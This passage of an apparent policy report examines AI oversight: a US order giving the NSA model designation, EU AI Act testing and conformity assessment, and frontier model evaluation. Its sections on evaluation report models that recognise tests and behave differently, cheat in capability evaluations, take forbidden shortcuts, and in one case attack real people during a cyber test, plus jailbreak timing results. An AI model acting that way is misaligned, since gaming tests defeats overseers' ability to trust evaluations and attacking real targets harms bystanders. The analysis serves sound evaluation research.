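Liu's objection that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it depends on how one reads an ambiguous sentence in the order. Three agencies, working with others, develop the benchmark and the threshold. The order then gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, in consultation with other officials. This could mean choosing the threshold, judging individual models, or both. Under any of these readings, the NSA helps write the test and its director makes the final decision on at least one of these matters.

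The NSA is a natural choice for this job because few organisations know as much about breaking into computers. But it also wants to use the models. "We want access to all the models," Kosiba said in August. Since designation opens the 30-day window, the agency has an interest in designating many models. A company that doesn't want the attention has an interest in avoiding designation, and no neutral party arbitrates between them.

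The federally funded research centres that Liu proposes as outside assessors include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. In the Federation of American Scientists paper, Liu argues that they already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and that they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. They are less independent of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, because that department would choose them and already holds contracts with them. They could still catch technical errors, but they might hesitate to tell their sponsor that its threshold was in the wrong place.

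*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the August meeting, describes two other arrangements, both still proposals from companies. Google wants an independent body, supported by industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits. Anthropic goes further: it favours mandatory tests and independent evaluation, and wants the government to have the power to block high-risk models.

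### Is there a good case for the secrecy?

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that keeping the benchmark classified stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. A developer that knew the test questions could also train its model to do well on them, or to do badly if it wanted to avoid designation.

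These reasons justify little secrecy about the framework itself. A hostile government would gain little from reading how American officials define "state-of-the-art" or how a company applies for a review. Hickok contrasts the order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish at least some of their criteria and outsiders can eventually examine the records. In a September letter to the president, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other groups, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, conceded that national security might justify withholding parts of the framework, but wanted its standards, structure and operating details made public.

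They also argued that secrecy favours the largest companies. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of their discussions. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) complains that everyone else has to work without seeing the framework. A company that has seen it can plan for a month of review and prepare the security arrangements, while a rival may learn of these requirements only when its own model is nearly finished. The disadvantage is probably modest so far, since Axios's sources said that many companies with less advanced systems were likely to fall outside the framework. It would grow if customers began to treat government review as a mark of quality.

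### How voluntary is it?

The case for voluntary participation is mainly practical. The government could start within months, without waiting for Congress, and it can change the procedure quickly as models improve. Companies may also share more about an unfinished model with officials who have no formal power to deny it a licence, and in return the companies get help with security. The drawback is that the developers with the most to hide are the most likely to stay away.

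In practice, companies may find it difficult to stay away. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company withdrew both models from all users. The department began lifting the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic had improved its safeguards. This did not conflict with the ban on mandatory licensing, which limits only what section 3 authorises, because export controls rest on other laws. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model is a national security risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime".

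If they are right, few leading American developers will decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service's concern about gaps in participation will matter less. But the companies would then face much of the pressure of a licensing system without the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law could give them.

### Testing a model to find out whether to test it

Classifying models by measured capability can be circular, because under the federal order a model's benchmark score determines whether it falls within the testing regime. A developer can calculate training compute before the model exists, but it can't know the benchmark score until someone has tested the model.

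The order lets developers ask whether a model under development is strong at hacking. This works for a developer that suspects it is and wants to know, but does nothing about one that has misjudged its model or would rather not find out. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, also found it unclear whether asking leads to government access or testing during development, and if so at what stage.

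Timing makes this worse, because the 30-day access applies to models that a company plans to release, and companies use their best models internally first. The institute estimates that these undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public ones in early 2026. OpenAI announced its o3 model four months before releasing it. If companies submit only versions that are nearly ready for launch, as officials reportedly asked, their staff may have used a model for months before the government establishes that it is covered, and a spy could steal it in that time.

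The institute would require or encourage companies to disclose any model, at any stage of development, that equals or beats their own best on the government's benchmark. Testing would happen earlier, but the approach would still be circular, because a company would need its new model's score on a classified benchmark to know whether to disclose the model. The government would have to share at least some version of the benchmark or test every promising model itself.

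Regulators can reduce the cost of testing by using training compute to decide which models to test. In a hypothetical year, developers produce 200 models, ten of them are dangerously good at hacking, and the government has time to test 40. Assuming the test is perfect, testing 40 models at random would find two of the dangerous ones on average. If the 40 models with the most training compute included eight of the ten, testing those would find eight. The other two would probably come from distillation or unusually efficient training, and lowering the compute threshold far enough to include them might mean testing 100 models. The EU's scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model below the threshold, provided that someone outside the company has noticed what it can do.

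## What a pre-deployment test can tell the next stage

An assessor uses a limited number of test cases to judge how a system will perform in the far larger number that will follow its release. What the assessor can infer from the results depends on the pass mark, the sample and the test conditions. With the newest AI models, it also depends on whether the model detected that it was being tested.

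### What the AI Act asks of tests

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before sale or first use, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its intended purpose (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A metric is the thing measured, such as the share of strokes that the brain-scan software misses, and a threshold is the worst value the provider will accept. Setting both in advance matters because a provider that picks its threshold after seeing the result can always pass.

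The Act sets no numerical thresholds, whereas China sets numerical pass marks for some AI services. The provider has to reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 doesn't specify who judges this, though in practice the provider does so first. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness (the ability to keep working despite errors and faults) and cybersecurity. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but doesn't require it to set values. The lack of thresholds is understandable, because no single figure would suit both a stroke detector and a CV ranker, but it means that a notified body may receive a miss rate of 6% and have no figure in the Act to compare it with.

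Providers must also give buyers the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, say how well it performs for particular groups of people.

Testing is tied to the intended purpose, so a provider that defines the purpose narrowly also narrows the test. Article 9 requires providers to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, but its sentence on what testing must ensure mentions only the intended purpose and the Act's requirements. The assessor may therefore receive a written analysis of misuse with no measurements to support it.

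### Trials on real people

Providers can also test a high-risk system outside the laboratory before they sell it. Under Article 60, the provider submits a plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where the test will take place. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The test can last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by up to another six after notifying the authority and explaining why.

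Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Police trials can go ahead without consent if asking for it would prevent the test and the trial doesn't harm the people involved. Qualified staff must oversee the trial, and authorities can inspect it without warning. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. After a serious incident, the provider must fix the problem immediately or suspend the trial.

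The July 2026 amendments extended these trials beyond the uses listed in Annex III to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys. A new Article 60a lets each EU country set up its own scheme for products in Section B, such as vehicles. Those schemes must follow most of the Article 60 conditions, but not the one about reversing outputs, presumably because some physical outcomes, such as a car failing to brake, can't be reversed.

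A trial like this should be more informative than a laboratory test, but the protections for participants also affect what it measures. Suppose the provider of the CV ranker runs a trial at a large employer. Applicants who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, and recruiters who know they are in a trial may check the rankings more carefully than they will a year later. The assessor therefore has to judge how far the results apply to ordinary use.

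### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose a laboratory runs a system 300 times and it never fails. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because a system that seldom fails can get through 300 trials by luck. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean run is:

(1 − p)^300

For p = 1%, this comes to about 0.049. A system that fails once in 100 uses therefore has roughly a 1 in 20 chance of passing without a failure, and a worse system has a smaller chance. After a test with no failures, statisticians put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound.

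At a failure rate of 1%, a million uses would produce 10,000 failures. The test can't rule out that many at the usual level of confidence, though the real number could be zero. To lower the bound on the failure rate to one in a million, the laboratory would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

Trials can easily fail to be independent. If the 300 trials were brain scans from 30 patients, ten from each, and the software reads either all of a patient's scans correctly or none, the laboratory has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound rises to 9.5%.

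The test conditions must also represent the conditions of use. Suppose a tenth of the scans in real hospitals come from portable scanners, the software misreads a fifth of those, and the laboratory's test included none. The software will then fail on at least 2% of scans in use, twice the upper bound from the test, even though the laboratory calculated that bound correctly. Article 10 requires test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, including of the people and places the system is meant for, but someone has to know that hospitals use portable scanners to make sure the test data includes their scans.

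Repeating a test can make a system look more reliable than it is. If a system fails 1% of the time and its provider tests it on 20 fresh sets of 300 cases, there is a 63% chance that at least one set will produce no failures. Article 9 requires the provider to set the threshold beforehand but doesn't limit how many times the provider can test, so an assessor needs records of every attempt.

Most systems fail sometimes, and then the threshold becomes ambiguous. The stroke software missed 60 strokes in 1,000, or 6%, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4.6% to 7.7%. If the provider had set a threshold of 7%, the software would pass on the observed rate but fail if the provider had to be 95% confident that the true rate was under 7%. The term "probabilistic thresholds" in Article 9 could refer to either test.

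### A proposal to let an authority set the failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority, rather than the provider, choose the threshold. The proposal follows aviation, where a function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. In the first of two stages, the authority would set the acceptable probability of failure and the domain in which it applies, meaning the range of variation in inputs, such as glare or camera noise, that the system must withstand. Levy and Perl compare this to a speed limit, which implicitly accepts a certain number of accidents.

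In the second stage, the developer puts an upper bound on the failure rate with two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to the inside of the model. For a system that looks for pedestrians, the procedure would go like this:

1. gRoMA draws a random sample of images that contain a pedestrian and keeps those that the system classifies correctly.
2. For each image, RoMA makes many slightly altered copies and records how confident the system was in its best wrong answer.
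3. RoMA checks whether these scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after rescaling them. If they do, it can calculate from the curve how often an alteration would make the wrong answer win, even if that happened in none of the copies.
4. gRoMA averages the results over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error, using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality.
5. The system passes if the total is no higher than the authority's figure.

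Under the AI Act, the provider both decides how much failure is tolerable and measures how much there is. The proposal is attractive because a public body would make that decision openly, and anyone with access to the system could repeat the measurement. The next stage would then receive a yes-or-no result with a known meaning.

There is less evidence that it works. In earlier research that Levy and Perl cite, RoMA was tested on small neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with about 300 neurons. Its estimates came within 1% of an exact count and took under 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. Levy and Perl's own illustrative case study of a car's emergency braking system reports no measured failure rate. They call it a proof of concept and say that full validation would need a real deployed system.

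The target they choose for the brakes, one failure in a billion hours, also looks out of reach with this method. They note that a developer can calculate the sample size in advance. At the 99% confidence they mention, even if every image got a perfect score, shrinking the Hoeffding margin to one in a billion would take:

ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10^-9)^2) ≈ 2.3 × 10^18 images

Testing against a threshold of one in a billion would take about 73 years at a billion images a second. The method agreed with an exact count to within 1%, but that doesn't show much about rates this low either. For a threshold of 1%, the same formula requires about 23,000 images, which a developer could manage. The method seems better suited to ordinary failure rates than to the aviation standard that inspired it.

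A formal guarantee is harder to get for language models. When researchers added random typing errors to the text, the scores often didn't follow a bell curve, so the guarantee no longer applied. The estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true values, but without the guarantee an authority couldn't use them to certify a system. The alternatives are to narrow the domain until the scores do follow a bell curve, or to check every possible input, which is rarely feasible.

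Levy and Perl say that the certificate doesn't cover hostile attacks, fairness, or conditions outside the chosen domain. The calculation also starts only from images that the system already gets right, so it would exclude the 60 strokes that the brain-scan software missed. An authority would therefore need a separate requirement for accuracy. A single failure rate doesn't distinguish minor failures from severe ones, whereas the AI Act defines risk by severity as well as probability. For a general-purpose model, it isn't clear what the domain would be, since users can ask for almost anything.

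### How developers and governments test frontier models

A frontier model has no single purpose to test it against, so testers measure its capabilities, safeguards and behaviour. Capability tests show what a model can do at its best, for example in hacking or biology. Safeguard tests show how much effort it takes to get past the model's protections. Behaviour tests show how often it does something that neither its developer nor its user wants, such as cheating or sabotage. Neither the EU nor any of the three US states sets a score that a model must reach before release.

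Developers do most of this testing themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models shows how a company can use a capability result to decide how to release a model, with the testing, classification and choice of safeguards all done in-house. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It then released the same model to the public as Fable 5.1, with additional safeguards, and to vetted users as Mythos 5.1, with looser ones.

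Some developers bring in outside evaluators. In June, METR (2026), an independent research group, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find out quickly what the model could not do. METR found no upper limit and concluded that it needed more hard tasks. Solving a task is good evidence that a model can do it, but once a model solves most of the tasks, the test no longer shows where its ability ends.

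The terms an outside evaluator works under affect what it can learn. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) worked unpaid, through the same kind of interface that software customers use, with some additional information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. METR examined an early version of the model in September and published its observations in November. A regulator relying on such a summary would want to know how much the model had changed between the examination and publication.

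Governments have their own testers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the science ministry, tests leading models' cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, autonomy, safeguards and influence over people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, but the federal order leaves the decision on covered models to the NSA.

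The UK's safeguard tests measure how long a model's protections withstand attack. Testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) timed how long they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. Between one generation of models and the next, the time rose from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold improvement according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still got around the protections of every system. A release decision based on this result has to assume how persistent attackers will be, because hours of resistance may deter a casual user but do little to stop a determined group.

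Capability scores can also be too high when a model cheats. UK AISI has caught models trying to cheat in its capability evaluations, and it treats its counts of these attempts as minimums because its monitor may miss some. If a model gets the answer by cheating, the tester learns something about its behaviour but not whether it could have done the task without cheating.

### Models that recognise a test

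All this testing assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. There is no reason to think a stroke detector distinguishes a laboratory's scans from a hospital's, but a language model can often detect that a scenario is artificial and may then behave differently. This problem affects high-risk systems as well as frontier models, since a provider can build a CV ranker on a language model.

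UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the announcement, that some of the changes have come faster than they anticipated. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how often the model was convinced it was being evaluated, or how often it acted differently as a result.

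A model's unprompted remarks can greatly understate how often it recognizes that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an earlier UK comparison of two Claude models. When testers asked afterwards whether the interaction had been an evaluation, the older model identified 12.5% of evaluations and the newer one 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the model mentioned being evaluated without being asked fell from 11.0% for the older model to 2.3% for the newer one. Judging by unprompted remarks alone, testers would have concluded that recognition was becoming less common.

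*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a simple classifier, trained separately on the internal activity of each of six models, to distinguish test prompts from prompts like those in real use. At each model's best layer, the classifier scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. This moderate result shows only that the information is present inside the model, not that the model uses it.

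The problem extends across companies and countries. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models' ability to recognize when they are being tested had risen within a few months from almost nothing to near the level of American models.

### Which way the results are biased

The evidence so far suggests that some models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested, and that this can bias the results in either direction. A model may behave well because it knows it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may also behave badly because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

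Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2 don't show in which direction test awareness biases the results. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored them. In 43% of transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let that shape a real choice, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. The criticism is fair, because an outside assessor can't adjust a result for a bias of unknown size and direction.

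*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Fable 5.2 behaved better when told it was being tested, a bias that could make test results look too favourable. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one test environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

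*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found a bias in the other direction. All six models it studied responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct purpose changed its success rate substantially, and giving it an incorrect purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction. The two findings may be compatible, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

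*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators count undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think that nothing is real. During one of the UK AISI's cyber evaluations in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

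### What this does to a certificate or release decision

If a model recognises that it is being tested, its behaviour may not represent how it would behave in real use. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 300 runs of a behaviour test, but in 288 of them (96%) it considers that it may be under evaluation. If the assessor sets those runs aside, 12 remain, and the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful behaviour rises from 1% to 22%. Excluding all 288 is the harshest reading, because many of them may be good evidence. But the assessor doesn't know which ones, and some of the remaining 12 may be no better, since models often recognise tests without saying so.

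Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would have the same bias. A second tester, such as a notified body using its power to retest, wouldn't help either if the model detected that test too. For high-risk systems, Article 9 also requires testing to ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, and a provider would struggle to show this if the system behaves differently when it detects a test.

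Comparisons between versions also become doubtful. If a new model misbehaves less than the last one, its developer may have trained it better, or the model may be better at recognizing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of these explains why models newer than Mythos 5 did better. A regulator that required each version to improve on the previous one before approving it could end up rewarding test recognition.

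Developers acknowledge the problem and still release models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The company's September system card raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cyber evaluations, and the company released the model with that rating.

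For now, a failed behaviour test is a better reason to hold a model back than a passed one is to release it. Safety tests that make models look worse than they are, as in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, would delay some releases unnecessarily, but that is usually less harmful than releasing an unsafe model.

### Attempts at a remedy

The most direct remedy is to make tests more realistic. UK AISI built a tool that simulates real deployment environments, based on Petri, an open-source testing program. It still warned about models recognizing tests, and about the small number of scenarios it had covered, when it described its results for one group of Claude models.

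Another approach is to rely less on tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and while staff use them, simulating deployment, and having auditors look for failures. Hsu and Arnesen have started to track the gap between test results and real use. These methods come closer to capturing how models ordinarily behave, but some of the data arrives only after people have begun using the model, which is late for a decision about release. Outside assessors would also depend on the developer for nearly all of the data.

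Researchers can also intervene inside a model to strengthen or weaken its sense of being tested, and see whether its behaviour changes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work in which this changed safety-relevant behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. An assessor could use such an experiment to estimate how far to trust a test that found no problems, but would need access to the model's internals, which METR's customer-style interface to Mythos 5.2 didn't provide.

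For some high-risk systems, an Article 60 trial may be the best remedy for models recognising that they are being tested. When a CV ranker built on a language model handles real applications for real jobs, the model has fewer artificial details to notice. Testing cyber capabilities under real conditions is dangerous, however. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave its agents internet access to mirror the tools of a real attacker, and that in a small number of runs they used it against real targets. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring, and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. The tighter controls make another incident less likely, but they may also make it easier for a model to notice that it is in a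 test.

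## Conformity assessment in the European Union

A company needs more than a good test report to sell a high-risk AI system in the EU. The provider must add the report to a larger file, complete a conformity assessment that covers both the file and its own working methods, sign a declaration and apply the CE marking. For most listed uses it must also register the system. Articles 43 to 49 of the AI Act cover the steps from the assessment onwards. The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no record yet of how many faulty systems the procedure stops.

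### From test report to market

The file is the technical documentation, and Annex IV of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated version, lists nine kinds of content for it. The provider describes what the system is for, how it was built and where the training data came from. The provider also explains why the performance metrics suit the system, and includes test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The file for the stroke software would include its 60 misses in 1,000 and its accuracy for particular groups of patients. A provider that ran 20 tests and filed only the best one would seem to break the requirement to include all test reports, although an assessor would need other evidence of the missing 19 to notice.

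The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures. Article 17 lists 13 subjects that these must cover, from design and data handling to incident reports and managers' responsibilities. Unlike the technical documentation, which concerns one product, the quality management system concerns the company. For the stroke software, it should specify how often staff test the software, who is accountable for the results, and what staff do when a hospital reports a missed stroke. Small companies can use a simplified form for the technical documentation, and many can also simplify parts of the quality management system.

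After a successful assessment, the provider signs the EU declaration of conformity. In it, the provider identifies the system, declares that it meets the requirements of the AI Act and of any other EU law that calls for such a declaration, and lists the standards it relied on. If a notified body took part, the provider also names that body and identifies its certificate. The provider issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility" and must keep it, with the rest of the file, for ten years.

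The provider then adds the CE marking, which also appears on products such as toys and lifts. Software can carry a digital version if users can easily reach it through the interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. For a system with a listed use, a marking without a number therefore means that the provider assessed the system itself, though few buyers are likely to know this.

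Finally, the provider of a system with a listed use enters it in an EU database. The entry describes the system's purpose, the data it uses and its basic operating logic, lists the countries where it is available, and includes copies of the declaration and the instructions for use. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead. Public authorities must also register their use of a listed system. Article 49 doesn't require registration for AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product.

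Anyone can look up a CV-ranking system's entry in the EU database and find its declared accuracy in the instructions for use. The test reports behind that figure stay with the provider unless a notified body assesses the system or an authority makes a reasoned request for them. Importers must check that the documentation, declaration and marking exist, but they don't have to judge whether the tests were adequate.

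### Who does the assessment

Providers must follow one of three routes under Article 43. The first, internal control (Annex VI), applies to seven of the eight areas in Annex III and involves no notified body or certificate. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, checks its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

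Annex VII describes assessment by a notified body. This assessment is required in the remaining area, biometrics, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for them, in which case the provider may choose internal control instead. For an Annex VII assessment, the provider applies to a notified body of its choice, which audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation of each AI system. If both are satisfactory, the notified body approves the quality management system and issues a certificate for the technical documentation. It then carries out periodic audits, for which the provider must open the premises where it designs and tests its systems.

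AI in regulated products follows the third route, the assessment procedure that product law already prescribes. The assessor also checks the system against the AI Act's requirements. If a system is both part of a regulated product and on the Annex III list, the product route applies.

A notified body can look progressively deeper into a system:

1. It reads the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if necessary by remote connection.
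2. It can demand more evidence or ask the provider to run further tests.
3. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
4. If all other reasonable means have failed, it can make a reasoned request for the trained model, including its parameters.

During later audits, the notified body may also retest systems it has already certified. But Annex VII allows it to look inside a model only as a last resort. This limit matters for systems built on language models, because an assessor may need to look inside the model to find out whether it behaves differently when it detects a test.

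### Certificates, refusals and emergencies

A certificate lasts at most four years for AI systems in listed high-risk uses and five years for those in regulated products, and the provider can have it extended after a reassessment. A substantial modification requires a new assessment even if the certificate has not expired. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a set deadline. Providers can appeal the notified body's decisions.

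Two rules in the Act are meant to discourage providers from trying one notified body after another until one grants a certificate. Each applicant must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, and a notified body that refuses a certificate must inform the others. Neither rule stops a provider from approaching notified bodies informally before it applies.

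Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority allow systems with listed uses onto the market in its own country before their assessment is finished. The authorisation is for a limited time and requires exceptional reasons, such as public security, the protection of life and health, or the protection of key infrastructure. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, and it has to do so quickly, without the finished assessment that would normally support that judgement. Other EU countries and the Commission have 15 days to object.

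In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can use a system first and request authorisation during or after use. If the request is refused, they must stop using the system immediately and discard all its outputs. For AI in products, only the emergency exceptions in product law apply.

### The modules A to H

Most EU product laws build their assessment procedures from a common set of modules. A manufacturer may use one module that covers both design and production, or combine module B, which covers design, with another that covers production.

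| Module | Covers | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| A | Design and production | The manufacturer checks everything itself |
| B | Design | A notified body examines the design or a specimen and certifies the type |
| C | Production, after B | The manufacturer checks that its products match the certified type |
| D | Production, after B | A notified body assesses the quality system for manufacturing and final inspection |
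| E | Production, after B | A notified body assesses the quality system for final inspection and testing only |
| F | Production, after B | A notified body checks every product or a random sample |
| G | Design and production | A notified body checks each individual product |
| H | Design and production | A notified body assesses the full quality system |

A number after the letter marks a variant. In A1, a notified body or the company's own accredited laboratory supervises tests of specific aspects of the product. In H1, a notified body examines the design as well as the quality system. Internal control under the AI Act corresponds to module A, and assessment by a notified body corresponds roughly to H1.

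Engineers devised the EU's conformity assessment modules for physical goods, where a well-designed product can still leave the factory with a bad weld. Copies of a program are identical, so a notified body that samples them under module F learns little by checking more than one. The faults are in the design and the training data, or they appear in use. CEN-CENELEC knew of no medical software maker that chose the routes based on modules B, D or F, even where the law allowed them. The makers all preferred full quality assurance.

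### Three systems on their way to market

The provider of a CV ranker must use internal control. It compiles the technical documentation, including the ranker's error rates for different groups of applicants, checks its own quality management system, signs the declaration of conformity, applies a CE marking without a notified body's number, and registers the system in the public part of the database. It can pay an outside expert for an opinion, but under Article 43 it can't get a notified body's certificate, even if it wants one to show to customers. Unless an authority asks for the file, the only people who ever check the test reports may be colleagues of those who wrote them.

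Suppose a provider sells a remote face-identification system, which searches camera images for people on a list, to a port operator with a legal basis for using it. The provider can choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. If these don't yet exist when the rules start to apply, a notified body must assess the system. Among other things, that body must check that the system is designed so that nobody acts on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The certificate lasts up to four years.

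If the police are to use the system, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body, so the provider can't choose its assessor. EU or national lawmakers can also exempt the police from the two-person check if they consider it disproportionate. The registration goes into a restricted section of the database and leaves out the operating logic and the details of any certificate. Outsiders therefore learn least about police use, even though it affects people's liberty most, but a public authority examines the system before the police get it.

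The AI stroke software that reads brain scans is a class III medical device, so its provider follows medical device law. In practice, the provider would almost certainly choose the procedure in which a notified body audits the quality management system and assesses the technical documentation. The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements at the same time, and the provider signs one declaration for both laws. Under the Act's new designation codes, the notified body would need to be competent in both medical devices and AI that processes images. The certificate it issues is valid for up to five years.

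The stroke software doesn't need an entry in the AI Act's database. If it also ranked emergency patients by urgency, which is a listed use, the provider would stay on the product route but would apparently have to register. The Commission must decide by August 2027 where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and can then limit the duplicate requirements. The assessor's list for the stroke software may therefore be shorter by the time the list is first used.

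### A map of the product laws

The AI Act relies on assessment procedures spread across a dozen product laws, and until this year nobody had published a full overview of which procedures apply to which products. Jacobs and colleagues read the laws and compiled one as a large table, with procedures as rows and product categories as columns. A cross marks each procedure that a manufacturer may use, and numbers beside the crosses show which procedures go together and which are alternatives. The table covers only the legal texts and doesn't measure how often any procedure finds a fault.

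The table below condenses their results on outside assessment. The answer for each product also largely determines whether its AI counts as high-risk.

| Product group | Does product law require an outside assessor? |
|---|---|
| Lifts, cableways, gas appliances | Yes |
| Medical devices | Yes for classes IIa, IIb and III, but not for most class I or custom-made devices |
| Laboratory diagnostics | Yes for classes B, C and D, but not for most of class A |
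| Protective equipment | Yes, except in the lowest of three risk categories |
| Equipment for explosive atmospheres | Depends on the category of equipment |
| Toys | Only if the manufacturer hasn't applied harmonised standards |
| Boats | Depends on size, design category and use of standards |
| Radio equipment | Not for basic safety; for some other requirements, only without full use of standards |

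The last row matters less since July, now that assessments required only because of radio interference no longer count towards the high-risk class.

Jacobs and colleagues found that every module from A to H is available for some product on the list. A manufacturer of mid-risk protective equipment, for example, uses modules B and C, under which a notified body examines a specimen and the manufacturer then checks its own production. H1, the module closest to the procedure legislators designed for AI, is available only for lifts and cableways. Medical device law has its own procedures.

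Jacobs and colleagues mainly object that modules B, C, F and G don't include an audit of the company's quality management system. This may not matter much for an ordinary helmet, but a system that keeps learning can deteriorate after the examination, or become more biased as its own outputs influence its later inputs. If nobody can fully predict what a system will do, the assessor also needs to know how the company will react when the system does something unexpected. Jacobs and colleagues therefore consider a one-time inspection of the product inconclusive, and want both an examination of the organisation and continuing surveillance of the system in use.

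Their argument seems right for systems that change after sale. It is weaker for systems that the provider freezes before the assessment, although the setting in which they are used can still change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner.

The Commission proposed adding the missing audit but also deleting the notified body's power to examine the documentation and run tests. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would only reverse the problem, because under module H an assessor could then approve the organisation without looking at the AI system at all. Legislators avoided this by keeping the tests in the final text, which also adds the audit and continuing surveillance.

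A toy maker that applies harmonised standards for both toy law and the AI Act can still do without an outside assessor, even for an AI safety component. But the audit rules that the amendments import from Annex VII describe the work of a notified body, and the text doesn't specify who does the audits when there isn't one. Presumably the toy maker would audit itself.

### Are the assessors qualified?

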